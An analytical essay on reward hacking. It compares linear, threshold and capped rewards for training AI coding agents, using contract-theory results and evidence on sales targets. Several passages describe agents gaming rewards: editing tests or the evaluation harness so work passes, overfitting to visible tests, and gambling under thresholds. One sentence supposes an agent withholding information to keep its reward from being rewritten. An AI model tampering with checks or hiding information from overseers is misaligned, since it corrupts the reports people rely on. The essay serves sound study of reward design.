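# Do simple linear rewards resist gaming by trained AI agents?

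## What is a reward scheme, and what counts as gaming it?

In reinforcement learning, a designer trains an AI system, called the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. The score is the reward, and the agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy so that behaviour that earned more reward becomes more likely. A reward scheme is the rule that turns observed results into reward. The designer has to choose this rule without being able to foresee everything a capable agent might do to raise its reward. An agent games the scheme when its behaviour raises the reward without a matching gain in what the designer wanted. AI researchers mostly call this reward hacking.

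Economists have studied a closely related problem since the 1970s. A principal, such as an employer, hires an agent whose work it cannot observe and writes a contract that ties pay to results. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the standard model. The agent picks one of several actions, each with a cost to the agent and a probability of leading to each possible outcome. The contract sets a payment for each outcome, which can never fall below zero, a rule called limited liability. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected payment minus cost, and the principal keeps the value of the outcome minus the payment.

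Their running example has outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal. The agent can idle, work moderately at cost 1, or work hard at cost 2. Moderate work gives even chances of the outcomes worth 1 and 7, and hard work raises the chance of the outcome worth 7 to five in six. The best possible contract pays 3 for that outcome and nothing otherwise, which leaves the principal 3.5 on average. A linear contract, which pays a fixed share of the outcome's value, leaves her at most 3. But she can find the better contract only if she knows the cost and odds of every action. The designer of an AI agent doesn't know these, and the case for linear schemes starts from that lack of knowledge.

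### A coding agent and four ways to reward it

In a simple example, a designer gives a software-repair agent a program with ten reported faults. She values the number of faults really repaired, which we call the output, y. She cannot observe y directly, so she writes one test per fault and counts how many pass when the agent has finished. That count is the measure, m, and she computes the reward from m. Software suits this sort of training because it can be run, so designers can build rewards from tests, coverage and execution traces, as *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, points out. The tests are still only a stand-in for y. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the group that trains the Qwen models, states that every verifier anyone can build is a proxy for human intent.

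Four schemes will do for most purposes:

| Tests passed, m | Linear: 0.1m | Linear bonus: max(0.2m − 1, 0) | Threshold: 1 if m ≥ 8, else 0 | Capped: min(0.2m, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Plotted against m, the linear reward is a straight line through the origin, so every extra pass adds the same amount. Adding a constant makes the scheme affine, which shifts the line up or down but keeps its slope. The linear bonus is zero up to five passes and then rises at a fixed rate, so its graph bends upwards once. The threshold bonus is a step that jumps from zero to the full bonus at the threshold. The capped reward rises up to five passes and then stays flat.

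Two of these are in everyday use. According to *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the standard way to train coding agents is with a threshold set at the very top, with a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) uses the same step with +1 and −1. The natural alternative is the pass rate, the number of tests passed divided by the number of tests, which is linear in m.

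Training works in roughly the same way with either. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, the designer scores each one, and the training algorithm compares each score with the average of the others. The algorithm then makes attempts more likely if they scored above that average and less likely if they scored below it. If every attempt fails under an all-or-nothing reward, the scores are identical and the agent learns nothing from the comparison, which is the usual complaint about thresholds in this field. Designers often add a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy.

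A pass rate can also be linear in tests passed without being linear in faults repaired. In the ten-fault example, each fault has one test, so the reward is linear in both, provided that the tests are accurate. Xu and colleagues found that in real test suites a few functions have a great many tests while most have very few, and that most tests check things that already worked before the agent changed anything. Suppose one of the ten faults has 91 tests and the other nine have one each. An agent that repairs only the heavily tested fault scores 0.91, while an agent that repairs the other nine scores 0.09. The reward is linear in tests passed, but it wrongly ranks the agent that repaired one fault above the agent that repaired nine.

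### Three routes to gaming

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, defines reward hacking as pursuing the measured score without doing the intended engineering work. Its auditors count an attempt only when the agent carries out the action and the commands themselves show the purpose. That rule is sensible for auditors, who have to judge particular runs, but it is too narrow for judging a reward scheme, because training can strengthen behaviour that raises reward without raising output, whether or not the run shows a purpose. The broader definition, which includes any behaviour that raises reward without a corresponding rise in output, covers three quite different kinds of behaviour.

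An agent can exploit the shape of the scheme even when no test result is false. Suppose the tests are perfect, so that m = y, and the agent has two ways of working. A careful method repairs seven faults every time. A reckless rewrite repairs all ten half the time and otherwise repairs none, which averages five. The linear reward gives 0.7 for the careful method and an average of 0.5 for the rewrite, so the agent and the designer both prefer the careful method. The rewrite earns more under the threshold at eight, where it averages 0.5 and the careful method earns nothing, and under the linear bonus, where it averages 0.5 and the careful method earns 0.4. The careful method also earns more under the capped reward, but an agent that stops after five repairs earns as much as one that makes all ten.

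An agent can also neglect what the designer does not measure. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies economic research on agents with several tasks to AI. In one example from that research, teachers paid by standardised test scores spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. The paper's best-known AI case is a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded an agent for points. The agent circled round the targets that gave points and never finished the course. It did earn the points, but finishing was not part of the reward. Bevan and Hood, in *What's measured is what matters* (2006), argue that governing the English health service by targets takes a part to stand for the whole. For the coding agent, the missing part might be a fault that no test covers, or code that the next programmer can read. It might also be the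 rest of a fault that the tests cover only in part. When the Qwen team reviewed its own agent's runs for *The Verification Horizon*, an automated reviewer flagged 30% of them for fitting the patch too closely to the tests that the agent could see.

The remaining route is falsification, where the agent changes the measurement instead of the work being measured. For example, the coding agent edits a test so that it always passes, or alters the program that runs the tests. In the same review, 3.69% of runs involved tampering with the tests' expected answers and 8.25% involved tampering with the evaluation machinery. Those runs passed less often than average (47% and 41%, against 60% for all runs), so tampering was not a reliable way to pass in that environment, which the team had already hardened. These are correlations, though, and the agent may have tampered more on tasks where it was failing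 anyway.

The Qwen team counts retrieving an existing solution to the fault as reward hacking, but this behaviour is harder to classify than the others on its list, because a copied fix does repair the fault. The agent did this in 4.32% of runs, and those runs passed 72% of the time. Whether it is gaming depends on what y is. The agent has done its job if the designer wants these ten faults gone, but a copied answer is useless to her if she wants a policy that can repair faults nobody has repaired before.

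The routes can also work together. *Examining organisational responses to performance-based financial incentive systems*, a study of staff flu vaccination in the English health service, considers whether the threshold effect in its data arose partly because hospitals manipulated their figures to reach a target. The rules left some choice over who counted as frontline staff, and a hospital could include nurses in training among the vaccinated but leave them out of the total. The study treats manipulation as a hypothesis, but if it happened, hospitals used the loose counting rules because the threshold gave them a reason to.

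The remedy depends on which route an agent is taking. Making the reward linear removes the advantage of the reckless rewrite, but it doesn't help with faults that no test covers. A linear reward also gives a forged pass the same credit as a real one. It may even make a single forgery worth more than it was under a threshold, where one extra pass usually earns nothing.

### What the designer may not know

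Theorems in favour of linear contracts come from models in which the principal lacks some information, though what she doesn't know varies from model to model. She judges each contract by its guarantee, which is her worst expected result across all the situations she considers possible, and looks for the contract with the best guarantee.

The designer may not know everything her agent can do. For example, she may know that her coding agent can read the program, write a patch and run it, but not whether it can also find the published fix or crash the test runner in a way that registers as success. Carroll (2015) proved in *Robustness and Linear Contracts* that, in this setting, no contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one.

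The designer may instead know every action and its average result, but not how widely the results spread around that average. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) shows that a linear contract again gives the best guarantee in this case. Suppose a method repairs seven faults on average. It might repair seven every time, or it might repair ten with probability 0.7 and none otherwise. Under the linear reward the agent expects 0.7 either way, since the average of 0.1y is 0.1 times the average of y. Under the threshold at eight, it expects 0 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, so the designer cannot predict what the agent will prefer without knowing the spread.

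The third possibility concerns the agent's beliefs about its environment. *Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs* (Rosenthal, 2025) considers a principal who does not know how the agent thinks effort turns into output. If the two agree on the average output of each level of effort, the best contract is a linear bonus, and under further conditions it is simply linear. For a trained agent, "beliefs" must mean the assumptions its behaviour reflects. A policy trained only on programs where the visible tests were the whole test suite may keep acting as if that were always true, and the designer may not know it.

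These are different results, though they recommend similar formulas. Rosenthal explains that linear pay works in Carroll's model because it aligns the agent's attitude to risk with the principal's, whereas in his own model it balances incentives for effort against the wage bill and need not align the two parties' preferences.

### Why the designer ends up rewarding the wrong thing

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a scholar of law and economics, argue that a designer who cares about y usually has no choice but to reward m, for the same reasons that people cannot write complete contracts. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" is incomplete, because it doesn't cover what happens if there is a hurricane or the peas are rotten.

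Contracts and rewards are incomplete for similar reasons. People who draft contracts cannot think of every circumstance, and neither can people who design rewards, which is why trained systems have unwanted side effects. Thinking through and drafting more terms takes effort, as does engineering a fuller reward. Contracts omit what no court could verify, much as rewards omit what nobody yet knows how to implement (a reward for code that a colleague will find easy to maintain might be an example). Parties to a contract sometimes leave gaps deliberately, expecting to renegotiate or to let a judge fill them when more is known. AI designers likewise plan to revise a reward later or have a third party complete it.

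The last pair is a looser match. People leave terms out of contracts for strategic reasons, such as to avoid revealing what they know. The authors concede that designers do not bargain with machines over rewards. The nearest parallels they offer are designers who withhold information from a learning system so that it generalises better, and a future agent that might withhold information so that nobody rewrites its reward.

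The parallel with contracts is imperfect, and the difference makes the AI designer's problem harder. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk round a vase in the way, even if the contract never mentions vases, because law, custom and reputation fill the gap. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has nothing similar to fill the gaps in its reward.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the economics of conflicting interests applies to AI agents, even though a trained agent gets its goal from the designer instead of arriving with preferences as a human worker does. They consider it enough that the stated reward differs from the designer's real goal. The agent acts to do well by its reward, the designer acts to do well by hers, and either may make the other do worse. They call such a system "weakly strategic"; it needs no hidden plan or wish to resist control. They keep "strongly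 strategic" for systems that rewrite their reward functions, alter their hardware or manipulate people, which they regarded as speculative in 2018. That boundary has not held up very well, because a coding agent can change what its reward is computed from by making an ordinary file edit to its tests.

### Linear in what, and robust to which ignorance?

If the designer could observe output y and reward the agent αy, for any positive α, most of the problem would disappear. Expected reward would be α times expected output, so, ignoring the agent's costs, the agent and the designer would rank every behaviour in the same order, including behaviours she had never imagined. Economists call the extreme case, where the agent keeps all the output, "selling the firm to the agent". Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield equate it with giving a robot the true human utility function, which assumes the problem is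 already solved.

What she can actually offer is αm, and

αm = αy + α(m − y).

The first term rewards real repairs, and the second rewards measurement error at the same rate. An agent that turns one failing test into a false pass therefore earns the same reward as it would for a repair. If the false pass is easier to produce, training will favour it.

The theorems do not cover this. In Carroll's model, an unknown action can have any cost and any distribution of output, but the principal always observes the output she actually receives, so his guarantee does not extend to an agent that edits the test file. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen also assume that the principal pays based on outcomes she sees correctly. Rosenthal's model comes closer because the principal can use y purely as a signal, without valuing it, but the agent can change that signal only by choosing how much effort to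 make.

Whether linear rewards resist gaming depends on whether the reward is linear in y or in m, and on whether the designer's uncertainty is about the agent's actions, the spread of their results or the agent's beliefs. The economists' strongest results are for rewards linear in y. But the designer of a coding agent has a reward linear in m at best, and some of the actions she doesn't know about are ways of changing m.

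## Why do thresholds and curved rewards invite gaming?

Suppose the designer measures output perfectly, so that m = y and the agent cannot forge a result. The agent can still game the reward scheme if its shape rewards something other than more output, as the threshold rewarded the reckless rewrite in the ten-fault example. Every scheme whose graph is not a straight line has this weakness somewhere, and the proof is short.

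### Why only a straight line works

Say the designer wants expected reward to depend on average output and on nothing else. Consider an agent that produces H with probability p and L otherwise. Its average output is pH + (1 − p)L, and its expected reward is p·w(H) + (1 − p)·w(L). A second agent produces that same average every time and earns w(pH + (1 − p)L). If only the average matters, the two must earn the same:

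w(pH + (1 − p)L) = p·w(H) + (1 − p)·w(L).

As p goes from 0 to 1, the left-hand side follows the graph of w from L to H, while the right-hand side follows the straight line between its endpoints. They agree for every p only if the graph is that line. If L is the lowest possible output and H the highest, the whole scheme must be affine, w(y) = αy + β. The converse also holds, because the expected value of αy + β is α times expected output plus β, however widely outputs vary.

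Under any reward scheme that is not linear in output, some pair of behaviours has the same average output but different expected rewards. Adding a small chance of the lowest output to the behaviour with the higher expected reward brings its average output below the other's. If the chance is small enough, its expected reward is still higher, so the agent gets more reward for producing less on average.

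An agent gains by making its results more uneven where the reward graph bends upwards, as a linear bonus does at its cutoff. Where the graph bends downwards, as at a cap, it gains by keeping its results steady. The damage depends on how much the agent can control the spread or timing of its results, and an agent with no such control cannot exploit a curve in this way.

### Gambling, bunching and smoothing

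To illustrate the loss from gaming with invented numbers, suppose the threshold scheme pays one bonus for each round in which output y reaches 100, and the capped scheme pays min(y, 80) for each round.

| Scheme | Better for the designer | Better for the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold, one round | 80 for certain (no bonus) | 120 or 0 at even odds, averaging 60 (half a bonus on average) |
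| Threshold, two rounds | 80 and 80, total 160 (no bonus) | 100 and 50, total 150 (one bonus) |
| Cap, two rounds | 160 and 0, total 160 (reward 80) | 70 and 70, total 140 (reward 140) |

The gamble in the top row lowers the designer's average output by a quarter, and the agent would accept far worse odds. A one-in-a-hundred chance of 120, with nothing otherwise, produces an average output of only 1.2, but it still earns the agent more reward on average than a certain 80. Under a linear reward, the agent gambles only if the chance of 120 is above two-thirds, the point above which the gamble's average output exceeds 80.

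A linear bonus falls in between. If it pays max(y − 50, 0), the certain 80 earns 30 and the gamble earns 70 times the chance of success, so the agent gambles once that chance exceeds 3/7. The designer loses whenever the chance is between 3/7 and 2/3, but the gambles the agent accepts average at least about 51.

The two-round threshold case involves no luck. The agent gives up 10 units of output to bring one round up to the target, and it only needs to be able to save work or rush it. Under the cap, the agent chooses not to produce 160 in one round because half of that output would earn nothing.

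A linear reward equals α times the total in all of these cases. An affine reward also adds a constant once per round, which makes no difference unless the agent can choose the number of rounds. If it can, and the constant is positive, it gets more reward by splitting one job into two.

### Agents that watch the score

Agents can often see their progress as they work. Once an agent has passed a threshold or can no longer reach it, it has no further reason to work. *The Effects of Quota Frequency on Sales Force Performance*, a field experiment with daily and monthly sales quotas, found that salespeople behave this way. Daily quotas helped mainly the weaker salespeople, by keeping them from giving up late in the month. But the strongest performers gave up more often early in the month under daily quotas, and the salesforce sold fewer of the expensive, high-margin products, which hurt profits.

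*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1987) gave the classic argument for linear pay in this setting. As Carroll describes the model, output follows a Brownian motion, a running total that random shocks push up and down, and the agent controls its drift, the average rate at which it grows. The principal can base pay on the entire path of the total, for example by paying extra for a strong recovery after a bad start. Yet under the best contract, pay depends only on the final total and is linear in it.

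A linear payment is optimal in the model because both parties have constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that their dislike of a given gamble doesn't change as they get richer or poorer. Past luck therefore doesn't affect the best incentive from now on. The principal wants to pay the same rate for progress at every moment, which adds up to a linear payment on total progress.

Holmström and Milgrom presented this as a result about robustness, since the agent has so many strategies to choose from. Carroll argues that it comes instead from the model's stationary structure, in which constant absolute risk aversion keeps the problem the same at every point in time. If the agent became more willing to take risks as its earnings grew, the best rate could depend on how the work had gone so far. In a passage that Carroll quotes, Holmström and Milgrom themselves write that robustness probably explains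 why linear rules are popular, but that their model does not make the point as effectively as they would like.

Their theorem is still useful because it shows that, in their setting, a designer who can see the whole history of the work wastes no information by rewarding only the total. But it is a weak basis for claiming that linear rewards resist gaming in general.

### Agents that can add noise

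Diamond (1998), in *Managerial Incentives*, bases his argument on the agent's freedom to gamble. His agent chooses between making an effort, which gives a high average output, and making none, which gives a low one. For either choice, the agent can pick any distribution of results with the right average, without extra effort. A linear contract is then optimal because, when the agent has so much freedom over the spread, only a linear relation ties the principal's expected gain to the agent's expected pay. Carroll considers the setup restrictive because it has only two levels of effort and makes every distribution with the same average equally easy to produce. He also points out that many other contracts are optimal in it.

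*Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2020) extends the idea to any level of effort. In its model, the agent works, sees a provisional result x, and can then add noise that makes the final output y random but keeps its average at x. The principal sees only y. A fund manager who is behind in the autumn and moves into riskier investments is doing roughly this.

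If an agent can take fair gambles on its result, its highest expected reward is given by the lowest curve that never bends upwards and never falls below the graph of the reward scheme. Barron and colleagues call this curve the concave closure. Wherever the curve lies above the graph, the agent can reach it by gambling between two points where they touch. With a threshold at 100, the curve rises in a straight line from zero to the full bonus at 100 and then stays flat. An agent with a provisional result of 80 can turn it into 100 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so it expects 0.8 of the bonus. For this kind of agent, a threshold bonus gives the same expected reward as a capped linear scheme, but it also leads the agent to gamble.

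Barron and colleagues prove that the principal does at least as well with a scheme that never bends upwards, and strictly better if either party dislikes risk. Such a scheme can be straight or bend downwards. Under limited liability, pay cannot fall below a minimum, so the cheapest way to motivate the agent is to concentrate pay on the highest outputs, which are the best evidence of effort. The principal would therefore like to bend the scheme upwards as far as she can, but the agent would respond by gambling, so she ends up with a straight line.

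The result depends on who minds risk and on what gambling costs:

- If neither party minds risk, any scheme whose lid is the same straight line does equally well. This includes some linear bonuses, although the agent may gamble under them. Linear pay is the only optimum if the principal is even slightly averse to risk.
- If the agent is averse to risk, the best scheme may bend downwards at high outputs, because giving it still more utility there becomes increasingly expensive.
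- If gambling is costly for the agent, the best scheme bends upwards, by exactly as much as the cost of gambling cancels out.

To check the last case with numbers, suppose adding noise lowers the agent's payoff by 0.001 times the variance it creates. The principal can then add 0.001y² to a linear reward. If an agent with a provisional 80 gambles on equal odds of 120 or 40, the extra term rises from 6.4 to an average of 8, a gain of 1.6. The variance is 1,600, so the noise also reduces the payoff by 1.6, and the agent has no reason to gamble. A mild upward curve is therefore safe if the principal knows that gambling lowers her agent's payoff and roughly by how much.

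Barron and colleagues also show that manipulating the timing of output is mathematically the same problem as gambling over output. When an agent divides a fixed total over a period and its rate of reward depends only on current output, the share of time it spends at each level of output acts as a probability. The agent therefore bunches its output where the reward curve bends upward and spreads it evenly where the curve bends downward. The equivalence requires the same scheme to apply throughout the period. A principal who can wait and pay for the cumulative total removes the timing game, but if that payment has a threshold, the agent can still gamble on the total.

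### What salespeople and managers do with targets

This timing game happens on a large scale at companies that pay for sales made within a quarter or a year. Barron and colleagues cite Oyer (1998), *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, as evidence. After accounting for ordinary seasonal changes, Oyer found that manufacturers sell more at the end of their fiscal year, and less at the start of the next, than they do mid-year. Their prices also vary with the fiscal year. We would expect these patterns if salespeople and executives pulled sales forward to meet annual targets, but company-wide figures don't show who moved a sale or why.

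*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) studies salespeople at a leading vendor of business software that paid accelerating commissions, so the percentage rose as a salesperson sold more. In an invented example, the rate is 5% on the first $500,000 of sales in a quarter and 10% after that. A salesperson who closes two $500,000 deals earns $50,000 if they fall in separate quarters and $75,000 if they fall in the same one. If she discounts the second deal by $50,000 to get the customer to sign early, she still earns $70,000. Her employer collects $50,000 less and pays $20,000 more in commission than if the deals had closed in separate quarters.

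*The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014) describes Larkin's study of close to 8,000 deals, averaging about $350,000 each, made by 412 salespeople over seven years. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned if it had closed a quarter earlier or later, and estimated the extra discount associated with the favourable quarter. He found that salespeople accepted significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal paid them more. The mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue.

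One of Kwak's readers, with 25 years in the industry, objected that salespeople can rarely give discounts above 30% without approval, and that end-of-quarter pressure comes mostly from managers. Larkin's method partly addresses this because it relates the discount to the salesperson's own gain from closing in that quarter. But managers have targets too. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents’ Behavior?*, used records from 244 firms to study sales managers close to a quota, who have a personal reason to keep weak subordinates and lower their quotas. Benson estimates that this motive explains 13–15% of quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers. So when both contracts have thresholds, a manager may well approve a discount that benefits the salesperson.

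Larkin's figure measures the cost of the gaming, not whether the vendor would have made more money with a linear commission. Kwak, who worked in the industry, suggests that accelerating commissions may pay for themselves by getting extra effort from salespeople. They may also attract overconfident people who work harder than their real chances justify. His own guess is that companies keep these plans because experienced salespeople would see any replacement as a pay cut.

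Michael Jensen, a finance scholar, argues in *Paying People to Lie* (2003) that companies should remove every kink, jump and curve from their pay formulas. He describes a heavy-equipment maker whose managers shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands so that they could book the sales in time for their bonuses, then finished assembling them at great expense in a warehouse near the customer. At another manufacturer, executives announced in September that prices would rise by 10% on 2 January, which gave customers a reason to order early. When it became clear in November that they would miss the bonus anyway, they announced the largest quarterly loss in the company's history. Jensen interprets this as managers moving costs into a year when they had already missed the bonus, to make the next year's target easier to reach.

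Jensen also objects to targets because of how companies set them. Managers know better than their superiors what their units can achieve, and if their bonuses depend on beating a target, they have a reason to understate what is achievable. Their superiors know this and respond by overstating it, so neither side gives the honest forecasts the company needs to coordinate its work. Linear pay removes this reason to lie, because a manager's pay no longer depends on her forecast.

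Jensen's cases illustrate the mechanism vividly, but they are anecdotes he selected for that purpose. He concedes that the evidence on costs is "not extensive", so his belief that reform could sometimes raise productivity by 50–100% is hard to accept as stated. He also overstates the remedy when he writes that linear formulas give people no incentive to lie or to game the system. Some of his own examples are fraud. In one, managers shipped fruit baskets that weighed the same as their product and booked them as sales, which a linear commission would also reward.

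### What a linear reward does not cure

Even if the designer measures output correctly, a linear reward makes the agent indifferent to risk, which she wants only if she is indifferent to risk herself. An agent that can choose between a guaranteed output of 80 and an even chance of 162 or 0 will take the gamble, because it averages 81. If she needs usable output every time, she has to count reliability as part of the output she rewards.

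A linear reward also has to keep falling all the way to the worst possible output. Suppose the agent can do harm, so that output can be negative, but reward stops at zero. The scheme is then a linear bonus with a cutoff at zero. An even chance of 170 or −200 averages −15, yet it earns more on average than a certain 80 because the loss reduces the reward only to zero. The principal in Barron and colleagues' model avoids this by starting the line at the worst possible output, so that even a result of zero earns something. The worse the possible losses, the more she pays for ordinary results, and the less effort she finds it worth asking for.

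Timing can matter again if the rate changes. An agent that expects a higher α next month will hold work back, and one that discounts future reward, as many reinforcement-learning agents do, will rush work even if it produces less as a result. Revising the terms based on past results has a similar effect. Managers who expect a good year to bring a tougher target may hold back effort, which economists call the ratchet effect. Researchers writing for LSE's blog say their study found this account of company targets "only half true at best". However large the effect is in companies, a designer who lowers α each time the agent does well would create the same incentive without any threshold.

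### When a threshold is the better choice

Sometimes the value of work jumps at a threshold. If a half-repaired program is useless to the designer, then her output y is 1 for a complete repair and 0 for anything less. A pass-or-fail reward, common in training language models, is then linear in y. The argument for linear rewards concerns the value of the results, which a count of repaired faults may measure poorly.

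Thresholds can also be better when the designer knows exactly what the agent can do. In the simplest case, she can see its actions and use what economists call a forcing contract, which punishes any deviation from the action she wants. In the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, Novikov (2026) notes that classic papers from the 1970s mention forcing contracts only in a remark on this case.

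If she sees only the output but knows every available action, a non-linear contract can still be best, as in the earlier example with outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7. According to Carroll, when there are two actions and finitely many possible outputs, the best way to get the agent to take the costlier action is to pay only for the output whose probability rises by the largest factor when the agent takes that action.

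Suppose the agent can work, at a cost of 6, or coast at no cost. Working produces an output of 100 with probability 0.8 and 50 otherwise, an average of 90. Coasting reverses those odds and averages 60. A bonus of 10 for reaching 100 is just enough to make the agent work, if it breaks ties in the designer's favour. The designer pays 8 on average and keeps 82. With a linear reward, she has to give the agent a fifth of output to make it work, so she pays 18 on average and keeps 72.

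Suppose the agent also has an option the designer didn't know about, a free gamble that produces 100 or 0 at even odds. Under the threshold, the gamble earns the agent 5 on average, while work earns 8 minus its cost of 6, or 2. The agent gambles, and the designer is left with 45 on average. Under the linear reward, the gamble earns 10 and work earns 18 minus 6, or 12, so the agent keeps working and the designer still gets 72.

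## What does a linear reward guarantee when some of the agent's options are unknown?

In the last example, an unforeseen gamble hurt the designer under the threshold reward but not under the linear one. That example alone proves little, because another unforeseen option might have hurt the designer more under the linear reward. Carroll's theorem is stronger because it covers everything else the agent might be able to do.

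### Where the guarantee comes from

In Carroll's model, the principal knows some of the actions the agent can take. The agent may have any number of others, and the principal assigns no probabilities to what they might be. Her guarantee is the lowest expected value of output minus pay across every set of actions that includes the known ones.

Suppose she pays a share α of output. Let U be the most the agent can expect to earn, after costs, from the known actions:

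U = the largest value of αE[y] − c among the known actions,

where E[y] is an action's expected output and c its cost. The guarantee follows in three steps.

1. The agent can always fall back on a known action, so it expects at least U from whatever it chooses.
2. Costs are never negative, so the agent's expected pay before costs is also at least U.
3. The principal keeps 1 − α of each unit of output and the agent gets α, so she keeps (1 − α)/α for every unit she pays.

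Her expected result is therefore at least

((1 − α)/α) · U.

Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort* gives an example. The principal knows of an action that produces 90 on average and costs the agent 10, and she pays the agent a third of output. The agent expects to earn 30 − 10 = 20 from this action. It will switch to another action only if that also earns it at least 20 after costs, so she must pay it at least 20 on average. She keeps twice what she pays, so she expects to keep at least 40.

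The argument holds whether the unknown action is a gamble, a shortcut or a better method than any the principal had thought of. The floor is also exact, because an unknown action can leave her with about 40, where the known action would have left her 60. In this worst case, the action costs the agent nothing and produces slightly more than 60 on average, so the agent slightly prefers it. Carroll notes that an earlier paper by Chassang contains the same calculation, so the main new result was that no other contract can do better.

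### How large the share should be

A larger share raises U but leaves the principal less of each unit. With one known action, her guarantee is

((1 − α)/α)(αE[y] − c) = E[y] + c − αE[y] − c/α.

Only the last two terms depend on α. Their product is always cE[y], so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

α = √(c/E[y]).

Each term then equals √(cE[y]), and the guarantee becomes

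E[y] + c − 2√(cE[y]) = (√E[y] − √c)².

If she knows several actions, she calculates this figure for each one whose expected output exceeds its cost, then uses the share for the action with the largest figure. The agent needs no pay for an action that costs it nothing. In Carroll's example, √(10/90) is a third, so the share was already the best one.

If a known action produces 50 or 150 with equal chance, at a cost of 25, its average output is 100. The best share is then √(25/100), or a half, and the guarantee is (10 − 5)² = 25.

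Half is more than the principal would need to pay if she were sure that the agent had no other productive action. A quarter of output would then just cover the agent's cost, and she would keep 75. But at a quarter share U is zero, and so is the guarantee, because the agent would switch to any free action that earned it anything. Paying half leaves her with 50 instead of 75 when the agent has no hidden options, but it raises her guarantee from 0 to 25.

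### The same job with a bonus

Suppose she instead pays a bonus b when output reaches 150. The known action earns the agent b/2 − 25. The damaging unknown action is a free gamble that produces 150 with probability p and nothing otherwise. The agent prefers it once pb exceeds b/2 − 25, so p need only be slightly more than 1/2 − 25/b. The principal is then left with p(150 − b), or about

(1/2 − 25/b)(150 − b) = 100 − b/2 − 3750/b.

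The best bonus is √7500, about 86.6, and it guarantees her only about 13.4. At that bonus the agent switches to a gamble with a 21% chance of success, which produces about 32 on average. Under the half share, the agent would not switch to anything that produced less than 50.

| Scheme | Principal's result if the known action is the agent's only productive one | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quarter share | 75 | 0 |
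| Half share | 50 | 25 |
| Bonus of 50 for reaching 150 | 75 | 0 |
| Bonus of 86.6 for reaching 150 | 56.7 | 13.4 |
| 57.7% share of output up to 100, nothing beyond | 56.7 | 13.4 |

Lowering the target to 50 reduces the guarantee to about 4.3, even with the best bonus. The bottom row shows the best capped share with a cap at 100. Its worst case is a free action that steadily produces about 32.

The bonus does worse because the known action's results vary. If that action always produced 100, still at a cost of 25, the principal could offer a bonus of 50 for reaching 100. The agent would earn 25 after costs, as it would with a half share. A free gamble on 100 would then need a 50% chance of success to tempt the agent, and the principal would still expect 25, so the two schemes tie. But when the action produces 50 or 150, a bonus for reaching 150 pays nothing half the time. The principal has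 to raise the bonus to keep the known action attractive, and the larger bonus also makes the free gamble more attractive.

### Why no other contract does better

Carroll's proof starts from an arbitrary contract and replaces it with a linear one. The original contract's graph has output on the horizontal axis and pay on the vertical axis. Each action corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its average output and average pay. Because these are averages of points on the graph, every action's point lies within the graph's convex hull, the area that a rubber band stretched around the graph would enclose.

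The agent accepts only points where its pay, shown by the height, is at least U. The principal's result at any point is the output, shown by the distance across, minus that pay. Except in some special cases, her worst acceptable point is at height U on the left edge of the hull, where the agent gets U for the least output. For the bonus of 86.6, that edge is the straight line from zero to the bonus at an output of 150, and the worst point has an output of 31.7 and pay of 18.3.

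We can draw a line that touches the hull at this worst point and has the whole graph on or below it. If the line itself is used as a contract, it pays at least as much as the old contract at every output, so the agent can still secure at least U from known actions. Every action now lies on the line. Because the line's slope is less than one, the principal's result rises as pay rises along it, and she can do no worse than at the old worst point. If the line includes a fixed payment at zero output, she can drop that payment, because it doesn't affect which action the agent prefers. This leaves a linear contract that guarantees at least as much as the original.

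In the example, the linear reward pays the agent 57.7% of output. The known action earns the agent 32.7 after costs, up from 18.3, and the guarantee rises from 13.4 to about 24. Lowering the agent's share to 50% raises the guarantee to 25.

In algebra, the line stands for an inequality,

y − w(y) ≥ κ + λw(y),

with constants κ and λ, where λ is positive. It limits how little the principal can keep for a given amount of pay, and every contract with a positive guarantee, apart from one that pays nothing, gets its guarantee from some inequality of this kind. A curved contract satisfies it with room to spare at some outputs, and that slack does nothing for the worst case. Under a linear contract the two sides are always equal.

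Carroll also gives a shorter proof, which he credits to Lucas Maestri. Take the known action the agent would choose under the old contract, and let α be the agent's average pay for it divided by its average output. A linear contract that pays the agent a fraction α of output gives both parties the same average earnings from that action as before. Suppose the agent now prefers an unknown action with, say, 40% of the known action's average output. Under the old contract, the agent might have had a different unknown action, with the same cost, that produced the known action's results 40% of the time and zero otherwise. The agent would have found it at least as attractive, and the principal would have earned no more than under the linear contract, so the old contract was open to a loss at least as large.

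The theorem allows other contracts to tie with the best linear one, as the bonus ties with the half share when output is always 100. Only linear contracts are best if every known action, other than doing nothing, has some chance of producing every possible output. Otherwise the principal can lower the pay at outputs that the known actions never produce without changing the guarantee.

### What the proof takes for granted

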